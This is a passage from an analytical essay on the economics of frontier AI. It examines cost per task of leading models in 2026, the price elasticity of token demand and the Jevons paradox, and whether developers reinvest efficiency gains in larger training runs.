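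Spending accounts for a much smaller share of the progress on the other tests. It explains roughly a fifth on SWE-bench Verified, where the coefficient falls from 1.10 to 0.89, and roughly a seventh on AIME, the mathematics test, where it falls from 2.60 to 2.20. The researchers suggest that the skills these two tests measure gained more from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

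The "half" estimate is fragile even on GPQA-Diamond. Among the seven record holders alone, β is 1.00 whether or not the regression includes price, and price has almost no effect. On AIME, the effect of price among the record holders is negative. With so few models, and with price and score both rising over time, a regression can hardly separate the two. In the larger sample, sellers may also charge more for a model because it scores well. Some of the link between price and score would then reflect what buyers will pay for quality, and the regression would overstate how much of the progress came from extra computing.

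### Cost per task in 2026

The data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025, and the trend continued at first. In tallies like those in *The Batch*, the cost of running Anthropic's best model through Artificial Analysis' whole index rose quickly.

*Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, put the cost at $1,498 for Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The Decoder reported $2,486 for Opus 4.6. By June 2026, it was reporting $9,940 for Fable 5, twice the cost of Opus 4.8 for a score 5.7% higher.

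Some of that rise comes from changes to the tests, because Artificial Analysis regularly replaces easy ones. Fable 5.1's cost per task rose from $3.76 on 1 September to $7.63 on 9 September after the tests changed, although its list price stayed the same. Models should therefore be compared on the same version of the index.

The next table gives five such comparisons. The firm's cost per task is an average over all tasks in the index, including those the model fails. The June figures come from Artificial Analysis, which began counting cached tokens that month. The November figure for Astra comes from its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

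| Date (2026) | Newer model (score, cost per task) | Earlier model (score, cost per task) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 (60, $3.25) | Opus 4.8 (56, $1.78) | +83% |
| July | Opus 5 (63, $2.34) | Fable 5 (62, $3.14) | −25% |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 (66, $3.76) | Opus 5 (63, $2.34) | +61% |
| 9 September | GPT-6 Astra (53, $3.26) | Fable 5.1 (53, $7.63) | −57% |
| November | Fable 5.2 (65, $26.54) | GPT-6 Astra (57, $6.24) | +325% |

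Each record-setting model cost more to use than the one before, and then a cheaper model matched it. Opus 5 matched Fable 5 within two months, and OpenAI released Astra two days after Fable 5.1 came out.

Fable 5.2 is the clearest example of a model whose tokens became cheaper while its tasks became more expensive. Anthropic cut its token prices by 20% on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), but it was still the most expensive of the 73 models that Artificial Analysis compared on cost. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* implies that the older model cost about $13 per task at full effort, about half as much as Fable 5.2.

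The cost per task of Anthropic's flagship at full effort rose 83% in June, 20% in September and about 100% in November. Together, these increases amount to a rise of about 4.5-fold in roughly half a year, already within the 3- to 18-fold range for a whole year. Three increases at one company are too few to extrapolate from, but they give no sign that costs at the very top have stopped rising.

The comparison is quite different one tier down. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked models in six fields of work, including law, finance and engineering. Opus 5.5 came first in all six, ahead of the much more expensive Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked above Fable 5.1 in three fields and had the same rounded score in two others. If all three models used the same number of tokens, the hypothetical agent job would cost $20 with Opus 5.5, $10 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $37.50 with Fable 5.1.

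Early in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had already taken first place on the index at less than half the cost of its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Lower-tier models don't always cost less to use. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Google's mid-tier model from May 2026 cost more to run through the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

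The best models therefore cost more to use if a buyer insists on the highest score at full effort, but not if the buyer will accept the best score from two or three months earlier.

### Who can afford the best model

From Artificial Analysis' chart, the programmer Simon Willison read a cost of about $0.028 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 50. The models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. On business strategy and operations tasks, The Decoder reported a cost of $3.48 for Fable 5 and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much for a lead of 12 points.

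Whether the lead is worth the money depends on how often the cheaper model fails. A buyer who needs a finished job also pays for the failed attempts, so the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, Anthropic reports a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. If an attempt cost $30 with Fable 5.2 and $20 with Opus 5.5, as in the invented job, a success would cost about $73 and $94. Fable 5.2 would be cheaper unless it used about 30% more tokens than Opus 5.5, which it may well do at full effort.

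This arithmetic assumes that a model that fails a task might succeed if it tries again. Often it will not, no matter how many cheap attempts it makes.

The case for the flagship, Fable 5.2, is much weaker for office work. On AA-Briefcase, it has an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 1785, compared with 1800 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) similarly finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better for most purposes, but well worth having for difficult, complex or long tasks. Turning down its effort does not solve the cost problem, because Fable 5.2 is less efficient at medium and low effort, according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026).

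Gundlach and colleagues worry that only users and organisations with large budgets will have access to the best models. So far Anthropic has kept Fable 5.2 open to ordinary subscribers, within usage limits. A firm that pays by the token and runs 5,000 tasks a year like those in the index would pay about $133,000 with Fable 5.2 and $31,000 with GPT-6 Astra. A law firm may find Fable 5.2's price of about $27 a task small for work that would take a lawyer a day, while a company that sorts customer complaints could not justify it. Richer buyers can also get answers sooner, since Anthropic sells a mode up to 2.5 times as fast at double the token price.

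Outside researchers who want to test the newest model can't settle for an older one, as most buyers can. A single run of Fable 5 through the index cost nearly $10,000 in June. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such costs have already shifted testing from academic groups to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data.

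## Do buyers spend more when tokens get cheaper?

Part of Premise 2 is that when tokens get cheaper, buyers use so many more of them that they save nothing. Total cost here means the yearly bill for one firm or for all buyers together. Whether the bill rises depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand.

### When a price cut raises spending

The elasticity, written ε here, is the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% fall in price. Spending is price times quantity, so for small changes the percentage change in spending is roughly the sum of the other two:

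change in spending ≈ (1 − ε) × change in price

A price cut raises spending only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, exceeds one. If ε is 0.7, a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.7%, so spending falls by about 0.3%. If ε is 1.5, the same cut raises use by about 1.5% and spending by about 0.5%.

The effects of a large cut compound. If the elasticity stays constant,

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − ε)

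When the price halves, this gives:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 29% lower |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times as much | 19% lower |
| 1 | twice as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 41% higher |

Use rises in every row, but spending rises only in the last.

### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons argued that more efficient furnaces and engines would use up Britain's coal faster, in answer to people who expected them to make it last longer. In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount between 1830 and 1863, yet total consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

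He argued that furnaces that burned less coal made more profit, which attracted new capital. Iron then became cheaper, people bought more of it, and the extra furnaces burned more coal than the better ones saved.

In AI, chip time corresponds to coal and tokens correspond to iron. Token use rises after a price cut at any elasticity above zero, but chip time rises only if the elasticity exceeds one. If better software halves the chip time per token and token use grows by half, total chip time falls by 25%. When sellers charge exactly what tokens cost them and chip rents hold steady, spending rises or falls with chip time.

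The two meanings are easy to confuse. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the paradox in its introduction as a rise in the quantity buyers demand, but in its formal model as a rise in total spending.

In June 2026, Rogelberg reported in Fortune that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though token prices had dropped more than 90% since 2023, and presented this as an example of the Jevons paradox. The doubling came from Silicon Data's index, which measures the average price per token, so it means that the average token people bought became twice as expensive. Total spending may well have risen too, but the index doesn't measure it, and a rise in the average price doesn't fit well as an example of how buyers respond to falling prices.

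### Why rising use does not reveal the elasticity

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The average price paid fell 17% a year, or about 39% over the whole period. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, a 1% price cut would raise use by about a fifth (an elasticity of about 19), which is implausible.

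Most of the growth must have other causes. Models improved, developers built agents that use far more tokens per task, and new customers joined the platform. Each of these changes would have increased token use even at the old price.

The elasticity also depends on which price is used. Zhang and colleagues calculated a quality-adjusted price, which holds capability, speed and a few other features constant. It fell 71% a year, and using it in the same crude calculation lowers the elasticity to about 3. The gap between 71% and 17% shows that buyers mostly moved to better models instead of paying less for the old quality.

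A second distortion has the opposite effect. Good models tend to cost more and also sell more, so a simple comparison of models can make buyers look indifferent to price. Measuring the elasticity properly requires a price change unrelated to a model's quality or to growth in demand. Such changes are hard to find, a difficulty economists call the identification problem. It is severe here because sellers seldom change the price of an existing model. In the OpenRouter data that Zhang and colleagues studied, the list price of a paid model version changed in only 3.5% of the weeks observed.

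*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) shows that model use can shift substantially without a price change. Fradkin tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, as new models came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took most of its traffic from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model from Google, grew quickly with no visible loss of traffic for comparable models, so it seems to have expanded the market. Fradkin left open how use responds to price, and warned that the response to a brief price change may differ from the response to a lasting one.

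### What the demand studies found

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, gives the crudest estimate. It finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This almost certainly understates how much buyers respond to a price cut, since expensive models from the leading developers are also among the most used, probably because they are better.

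Demirer and colleagues removed quality from the comparison. Many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices, and the model is identical whichever host runs it. Using 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an equation of this form:

log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + fixed effects + error

Fixed effects are separate constants for each group in the data, which absorb whatever is special about that group. The elasticity is 0.55 with a constant for each date only, and rises to 1.08 with a constant for each model as well, because the estimate no longer mixes the effect of price with that of model quality. The preferred version has a constant for every pairing of model and host and for every model on every day. It measures how a host's sales of a model change when that host's price falls relative to other hosts of the same model, and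 gives an elasticity of 1.11.

The central estimate seems just high enough for spending to rise when prices fall, but the standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If the price halved, spending would rise by 8% at the central estimate, with a 95% interval from a 20% fall to a 45% rise.

A bigger problem is that the estimate counts customers who move from one host to another. If a host cuts its price and takes all its new business from a rival, its sales rise but the market's total stays the same. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response involves no decision by a buyer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller than 1.11 and that a short-run rise in spending is unlikely.

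Zhang and colleagues compared model versions, controlling for capability, speed, developer and week, and found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. They had hoped to use DeepSeek's cheap models of January 2025 as a natural experiment, since a new low-priced rival makes every other model relatively more expensive. But posted prices barely moved, and when they ran the same calculation on each of the 26 eight-week windows in their data, the result for the DeepSeek window was in the middle. They therefore treat 0.7 as a comparison across models, which will be too low if expensive models have advantages that the controls miss.

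Economic theory gives another reason to suspect that 0.7 is too low for a single version. If elasticity were below one, a seller could take in more money by raising its price, even though it would sell fewer tokens, so a profit-seeking seller would not stay at that price.

| Study | What it compares | Elasticity | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05 to 0.07 | Better models cost more and sell more |
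| Zhang and colleagues | Different versions, with controls | about 0.7 | Unmeasured quality lowers it, switching between versions raises it |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same version over time | 0.36 | Few price changes, so very imprecise |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model at different hosts | 1.11 | Switching between hosts raises it |

None of these estimates measures the elasticity of the whole market, which premise 2 depends on. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by editing one line of code, so they are more sensitive to price than most buyers, and the data leave out large firms with negotiated contracts. The evidence points to a market elasticity below one over days or weeks, although nobody has measured it directly.

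The response could be different in the longer run. Demirer and colleagues note that firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so a price cut may produce most of its extra use a year or more later. In Scottish iron, the response took 33 years. Rogelberg reports Bain figures showing that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level, which means spending rose to about 2.75 times. This is consistent with a strong long-run response, but coding agents also spread in 2025, so we can't tell from Bain's figures, or from OpenRouter's, how much of the growth came from lower prices.

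### Falling prices in 2026

Three data series have tracked prices through the sharp falls of 2026, and they cover different buyers.

According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the company sees the card and bill payments of more than 70,000 American businesses. Ramp's token price index covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips reported in October that the index had fallen 48% from a peak of $1.22 per million tokens in late February. Silicon Data's index covers a broader mix of models, weighted by volume.

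The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from customers' applications to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. According to Woolf, the average cost per token on the gateway had fallen to 43.3% of its April level by October.

For spending to stay the same, token use must be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − the fall in price). After a 48% fall, use must rise to 1.92 times its earlier level (1 ÷ 0.52).

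| Series | Fall in average price | Growth in use that keeps spending level | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 48% since late February | 1.92-fold | Flat in August and September, slightly up in October |
| Silicon Data | 54% since late May | 2.17-fold | Not measured |
| Vercel | 57% since April | 2.31-fold | Still rising in October |

Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September but did not spend more. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that this was the first time that had happened. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the update of 11 November, reports that spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. Phillips was still describing a sharp slowdown at the end of November. This evidence suggests that business spending has stopped growing quickly but has not fallen.

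Flat spending means that use grew just enough to offset the fall in price, which looks like an elasticity of one. The response to price was probably weaker, because use would have grown somewhat anyway. For example, if the price falls 20%, use must grow 25% to keep spending flat. If use would have grown 10% at the old price, the lower price accounts for only a 13.6% rise (1.25 ÷ 1.10), and the elasticity is about 0.57.

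Something else may have held demand down in those months, in which case this reasoning fails. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) mentions that many engineers take time off in August. New customers were also adding little to demand by then. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose only 0.34 percentage points that month, and the share paying OpenAI rose 0.09.

At first sight, Vercel's figures are more favourable to premise 2. Vercel published the figures for May, and those for June and July come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The July figure for tokens follows from the other two.

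| Month in 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | +19% |
| June | +29% | +27% | −2% |
| July | +59% | +37% | −14% |

From April to July, tokens and spending on Vercel's gateway both grew about 2.5-fold, while the average price ended within 2% of where it began, so price cannot explain that growth. Nearly all of the fall in the average price came after July. Spending kept rising then, but it had already been rising by more than a quarter every month. The gateway's traffic also includes teams that have only just joined, so total spending can rise quickly even if customers respond very little to price.

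### Why the series disagree

Ramp and Vercel disagree partly because their customers differ. Ramp covers American businesses of all kinds, while Vercel's customers mostly build software that runs on AI, so their token use grows when their products gain users. Ramp also sells tools for managing AI spending, so its customers may watch their costs more closely than most.

Cached tokens can lower a buyer's average price per token while the bill goes up. In an invented example, a firm pays $2 per million tokens of new text and 20 cents per million cached tokens. It first buys 1 million of each for $2.20, an average of $1.10 per million. It then moves to longer agent jobs and buys 1 million new tokens and 9 million cached ones for $3.80, an average of 38 cents per million. The average price falls 65%, token use rises fivefold and spending rises 73%, although the price of each type of token stays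 the same.

Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that caching discounts are one reason prices have fallen. These discounts are likely to matter a great deal at Vercel, where agents produced 59% of all tokens in the first report, twice their share six months earlier. Ramp (2026) also includes caching discounts in its effective prices.

Buyers can also lower the average price by choosing cheaper models. In April 2026, Ramp's customers paid an effective $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a firm that moved its work from Opus to Sonnet would cut its average price by 38%. The spending rule assumes that sellers set the price and buyers then choose how much to use. When buyers switch models to save money, the lower price partly results from their decision to spend less, so it makes little sense to calculate an elasticity from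 the index.

Switching was visible well before 2026. OpenRouter's daily tokens grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, while its daily revenue grew a little more than twofold, according to Fradkin's data. He valued every token at April prices, so the average price roughly halved only because the mix of tokens changed.

The data series differ on which models buyers are moving to. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, says some customers are moving work from frontier models to open ones. Vercel's data fit this account. Open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on its gateway in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of the spending. An open-weight token therefore cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as a token from other models.

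Ramp instead sees growth in mid-priced closed models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Frontier models fell from 53% of tokens at their August peak to 45% in September, and only 3.6% of businesses used open-source models. Ramp detects those users through payments to routing platforms such as OpenRouter, and its price index leaves out open-weight models. Both accounts can therefore be accurate for their own customers.

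The shift to cheaper models is the best evidence against premise 2, because it lets buyers do more work for the same money or less.

### Company budgets and the largest buyers

Stories about companies overrunning their AI budgets show how fast use can grow, but they are poor evidence of how buyers respond to lower prices. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, as its use of Anthropic's Claude Code grew. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Rogelberg. The overrun came from growing use, when Ramp's index had only just begun to fall.

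Under a cap like Uber's, an employee who always reaches the limit spends $1,500 whatever the token price, so their use doubles when the price halves (an elasticity of exactly one). The cap doesn't affect employees who spend less than the limit. Some of Ramp's customers have made a cheaper model the company-wide default, which lowers spending even if no model's price changes.

The total depends mostly on a small number of firms, as the top 1% of spenders bring in about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, according to Roytburg. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis dismissed the budget stories on these grounds, estimating that the heaviest customers were at very little risk of cutting back that year. *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations* (2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, cites Ramp data for that month that seemed to support this estimate, with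 AI spending per employee up nearly 50% among the top 1% of firms. Citadel argues that cheaper AI may raise consumption enough to support the revenue that investors expect.

In August, spending per employee in the same group fell 9.7%, from $7,976 a month to $7,205. The group is small and its figures are volatile. Ramp had revised July's number up from about $7,400 to include late transactions, so part of the fall comes from the higher starting point. The group's spending rose again in October. Even so, Phillips reported that Kharazian said in late November that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest. These companies already know how to use AI and have the most to gain from cheaper tokens, so under premise 2 we would expect the opposite.

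## Why developers put efficiency gains into larger models

Premise 3 is that developers spend the savings from better methods and chips on larger models. Total cost here means what a developer spends on development each year. Some published figures mix this with serving cost, which limits their value as evidence.

### The argument for reinvestment

The best-known version of the argument dates from January 2025, just after DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei supposes that a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Then someone finds a method that halves the compute needed for any score. A developer can now reach 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million.

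The developer can also keep spending $100 million. In this example, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 points, so a doubling adds about 6, and the $100 million model would solve about 66% of the tasks. Amodei says developers choose the better model because a more intelligent system is so valuable to them. He guessed efficiency gains were about 4-fold a year.

Amodei makes two different claims in his essay. In one passage he says that efficiency gains cause companies to spend more on training, and in another that companies use the gains to train smarter models at the cost they had already planned. Premise 3 requires only the second, weaker claim, since savings that developers fully reinvest don't lower the total. Amodei had an interest in the matter. His company was raising money to train larger models, and he wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China,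 which would matter less if good models needed few chips.

Epoch AI published a fuller argument in the same period and named two mechanisms. The performance effect is that a better method raises the score a very large training run can reach, which makes the large run more attractive. The substitution effect is that cheaper AI replaces other things, above all human labour, so customers spend more on it. The substitution effect is a form of premise 2, which the demand studies gave little support over short periods. The performance effect bears on premise 3.

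Some efficiency gains do little or nothing to improve the most capable models. Distillation, for example, mostly lets more developers reach a level of performance that someone has already reached. But Epoch AI thinks the design changes in DeepSeek's V3 model should also help models larger than any yet trained, and so encourage developers to build them.

Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. This shows that spending can rise despite efficiency gains. It is weaker evidence that the gains caused the rise, because investors might have paid for larger models anyway.

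The essay's history of computing shows that premise 3 can hold for decades and then fail. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, as computing became enormously cheaper. The share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% by early 2025, although computing had kept getting cheaper.

Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, much as a person who owns one phone gains little from a second. It expects AI to be different if AI can do most human work, because wages are about 60% of the American economy. Companies would then have reason to spend up to a hundred times as much on computing as they do now. The argument depends heavily on this forecast about future systems.

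### When greater efficiency raises spending

A small model makes the disagreement exact. Let D be what a developer spends on development and A its efficiency, meaning the effective compute that each dollar buys. A doubles if a new method halves the compute needed for a given score, or if chips become twice as good for the money. The developer's effective compute is A × D, and its revenue R depends on that amount. It chooses D to maximise

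R(A × D) − D

At the best choice, the last dollar spent brings in exactly one dollar of revenue. Writing x for effective compute, this condition becomes

D = x × R′(x)

A developer's best level of spending is about a hundred times the revenue that 1% more effective compute would bring in. Greater efficiency always leads the developer to use more effective compute, but it raises spending only if an extra 1% brings in more dollars at a large scale than at a small one.

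If revenue grows as a power of effective compute, R = c × x^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, then solving for D gives spending proportional to A^(θ/(1 − θ)). The other rows of the table use the same condition with different revenue curves.

| How revenue depends on effective compute | Best spending after a 4-fold efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Power, θ = 1/2 (10 times the compute brings 3.2 times the revenue) | 4 times as much |
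| Power, θ = 1/3 (10 times the compute brings 2.2 times the revenue) | 2 times as much |
| Logarithm (10 times the compute always adds the same number of dollars) | unchanged |
| Fixed ceiling that the developer has already reached | a quarter as much |

For example, suppose a developer with θ = 1/2 spends $100 million and earns $200 million in revenue. After a 4-fold efficiency gain, it could earn the same revenue by spending only $25 million, for a profit of $175 million. Under these assumptions, it would make more profit by spending $400 million, which would bring in $800 million in revenue and leave a profit of $400 million.

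This is another form of the elasticity in the previous section. Efficiency lowers the price of effective compute, and a power curve implies that the developer's demand for it has an elasticity of 1/(1 − θ), which is always above one. Assuming a power curve therefore means assuming that efficiency raises spending.

Amodei's example doesn't show which curve applies. His scores rise with the logarithm of spending, so if revenue were proportional to the score, efficiency gains would leave spending unchanged. Spending would rise only if each further point were worth more than the last. Amodei thinks it is, since another tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and that of someone with a doctorate.

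### Which case fits AI

Revenue figures seem at first to rule out both a logarithmic return to compute and a ceiling. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Effective compute also grew by large multiples each year, so if revenue had followed its logarithm, the two companies would have added roughly the same number of dollars each year.

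Compute in frontier training runs grew about 5-fold a year and methods improved about 3-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 15-fold a year. If revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year in response, a crude estimate of θ is 0.4 to 0.5. A 4-fold efficiency gain would then raise spending 2.6- to 4.3-fold.

The estimate is almost certainly too high. It assumes that larger training runs caused all the growth in revenue, although new customers were arriving and software companies were learning to build agents. Some of that revenue would have come even with 2024 models. Attempts to estimate an elasticity from OpenRouter's traffic failed for the same reason. Nobody has measured how much revenue a developer would lose if it trained a smaller model and everything else stayed the same.

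Evidence on buyers also counts against a high θ. Ramp's customers moved towards mid-priced models in September 2026, and Opus 5.5 matched or beat a much more expensive model in six fields of work. The most capable models may still earn enough to justify their cost, but the curve seems likely to be flatter for everyday work than for the hardest tasks.

### Rivals and endogenous sunk costs

Competition gives developers a further reason to spend. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion a year, and each one's share of the revenue equals its share of their combined effective compute. In equilibrium, each spends $25 billion on development and earns $50 billion in revenue. If one cuts its spending to $12.5 billion while the other doesn't, its revenue drops to a third of the market and its profit falls from $25 billion to about $21 billion.

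If a new method doubles the efficiency of both developers, neither gains an advantage over the other, so each still spends $25 billion. Spending in this contest depends on how much revenue there is to win. Customers get better models, which may enlarge the market. If the market doubles to $200 billion, each developer spends $50 billion.

The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives a general theory of such industries. Some sunk costs are exogenous, such as the price of a plant of efficient size, which depends on technology. When the market grows, it has room for more plants, and more firms enter. Other sunk costs are endogenous, because firms decide how much to spend on research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product. A larger market makes each improvement worth more, so the leading firms spend more, and newcomers have to match them. Sutton predicts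 that fixed spending grows with the market, and that a few firms keep large shares of it however large it becomes.

He tested this on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, large markets could support many small producers, but in those with heavy advertising, a few firms kept much of the market even in the largest countries. By comparing tokens to salt, Roytburg is predicting that AI will behave like the industries with exogenous costs.

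The theory applies to AI only if enough buyers will pay extra for a better product and the cost of quality is mainly fixed. The move to mid-priced models puts the first condition in doubt. The second is also doubtful because improving quality in AI raises both fixed and running costs. A larger model costs more to train and more to run, and a reasoning model can improve its answer by using more tokens. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) emphasizes this last point, since a smaller model that reasons for longer can beat a larger one on some tasks without the expense of a larger training run.

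Rivals can also learn from the leader, which weakens the pressure to match its spending. Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a rival that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

Chip making has followed Sutton's pattern for decades. Transistors became millions of times cheaper, while leading chip factories became steadily more expensive. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. The newest ones cost around $20 billion. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to do so.

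The comparison supports premise 3 by showing that units can stay cheap and fixed costs high for half a century. It also shows how the total cost could stop growing. After 2000, factories kept getting more expensive, but computing's share of the economy fell, partly because fewer companies were building factories. If some AI developers drop out, the cost of staying at the frontier could keep rising for each remaining developer while the industry's total development cost levels off.

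An AI model is harder to pay for than a chip factory because it can lose most of its customers within months of its successor's release. A factory that is no longer the most advanced can still earn money for many years by making simpler chips.

### What developers have spent

The published trends all point upwards, though at very different speeds.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
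| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5-fold | 2020 to 2026 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | 2020 to 2026 |
| Cost of the most expensive known run | about 2-fold | March 2023 to July 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute for research and training | about 1.8-fold | 2024 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on all compute | 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on all compute | 3-fold | to late 2026 |

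The top two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, and allow a rough test of Amodei's claim. Compute per run grew 5-fold a year while cost grew 3.5-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. That is close to the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI measures separately. Developers put the whole gain from cheaper chips into larger runs and also spent several times more money each year.

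The cost of the single most expensive training run has grown more slowly. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about 2-fold a year. According to Grogan, Amodei expected in April 2024 that runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. No public estimate comes near that, though the estimates cover only some models and leading developers disclose little.

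Total spending on compute has risen faster than the known cost of training any one model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 18 November 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Annual spending at that rate would be about 90 times the 2023 total, a little over three years later.

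These totals include serving cost, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase went into new models. OpenAI's research and training spending is a closer measure. It rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, an 80% increase in a cost that better methods and chips were expected to reduce.

### Final training runs and experiments

The publicized cost of training a model usually covers only the final run, which produces the version customers use. Before that run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models it never releases.

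*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share of that spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations used to train each released model by the number a chip performs per hour in practice, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rent of $1.50 to $3 per hour. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

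| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Even so, all three companies spent most of their research and training money on work other than final training runs. If OpenAI had trained its released models for free in 2024, that spending would have fallen by less than a tenth.

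DeepSeek's famous cost figure covers only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts that run at 2.79 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. At $2 an hour, the DeepSeek run would have cost about $5.6 million. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, and concludes that the company's total spending was not vastly different from that of American developers.

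Experiments are expensive partly because finding the most valuable improvements takes a lot of compute. Josephson's team distinguished improvements that help models of any size from those that help only at a large scale. They tested several on a language model with 165 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured how much extra compute the model would have needed to do as well without each one. Three that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a gain of 10- to 50-fold, but only in large models.

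Josephson concludes that hardware and algorithms are complements, so more compute helps a developer find better methods as well as run larger models. He tested one small model and relied on published work for the large-scale gains, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of high-end chips.

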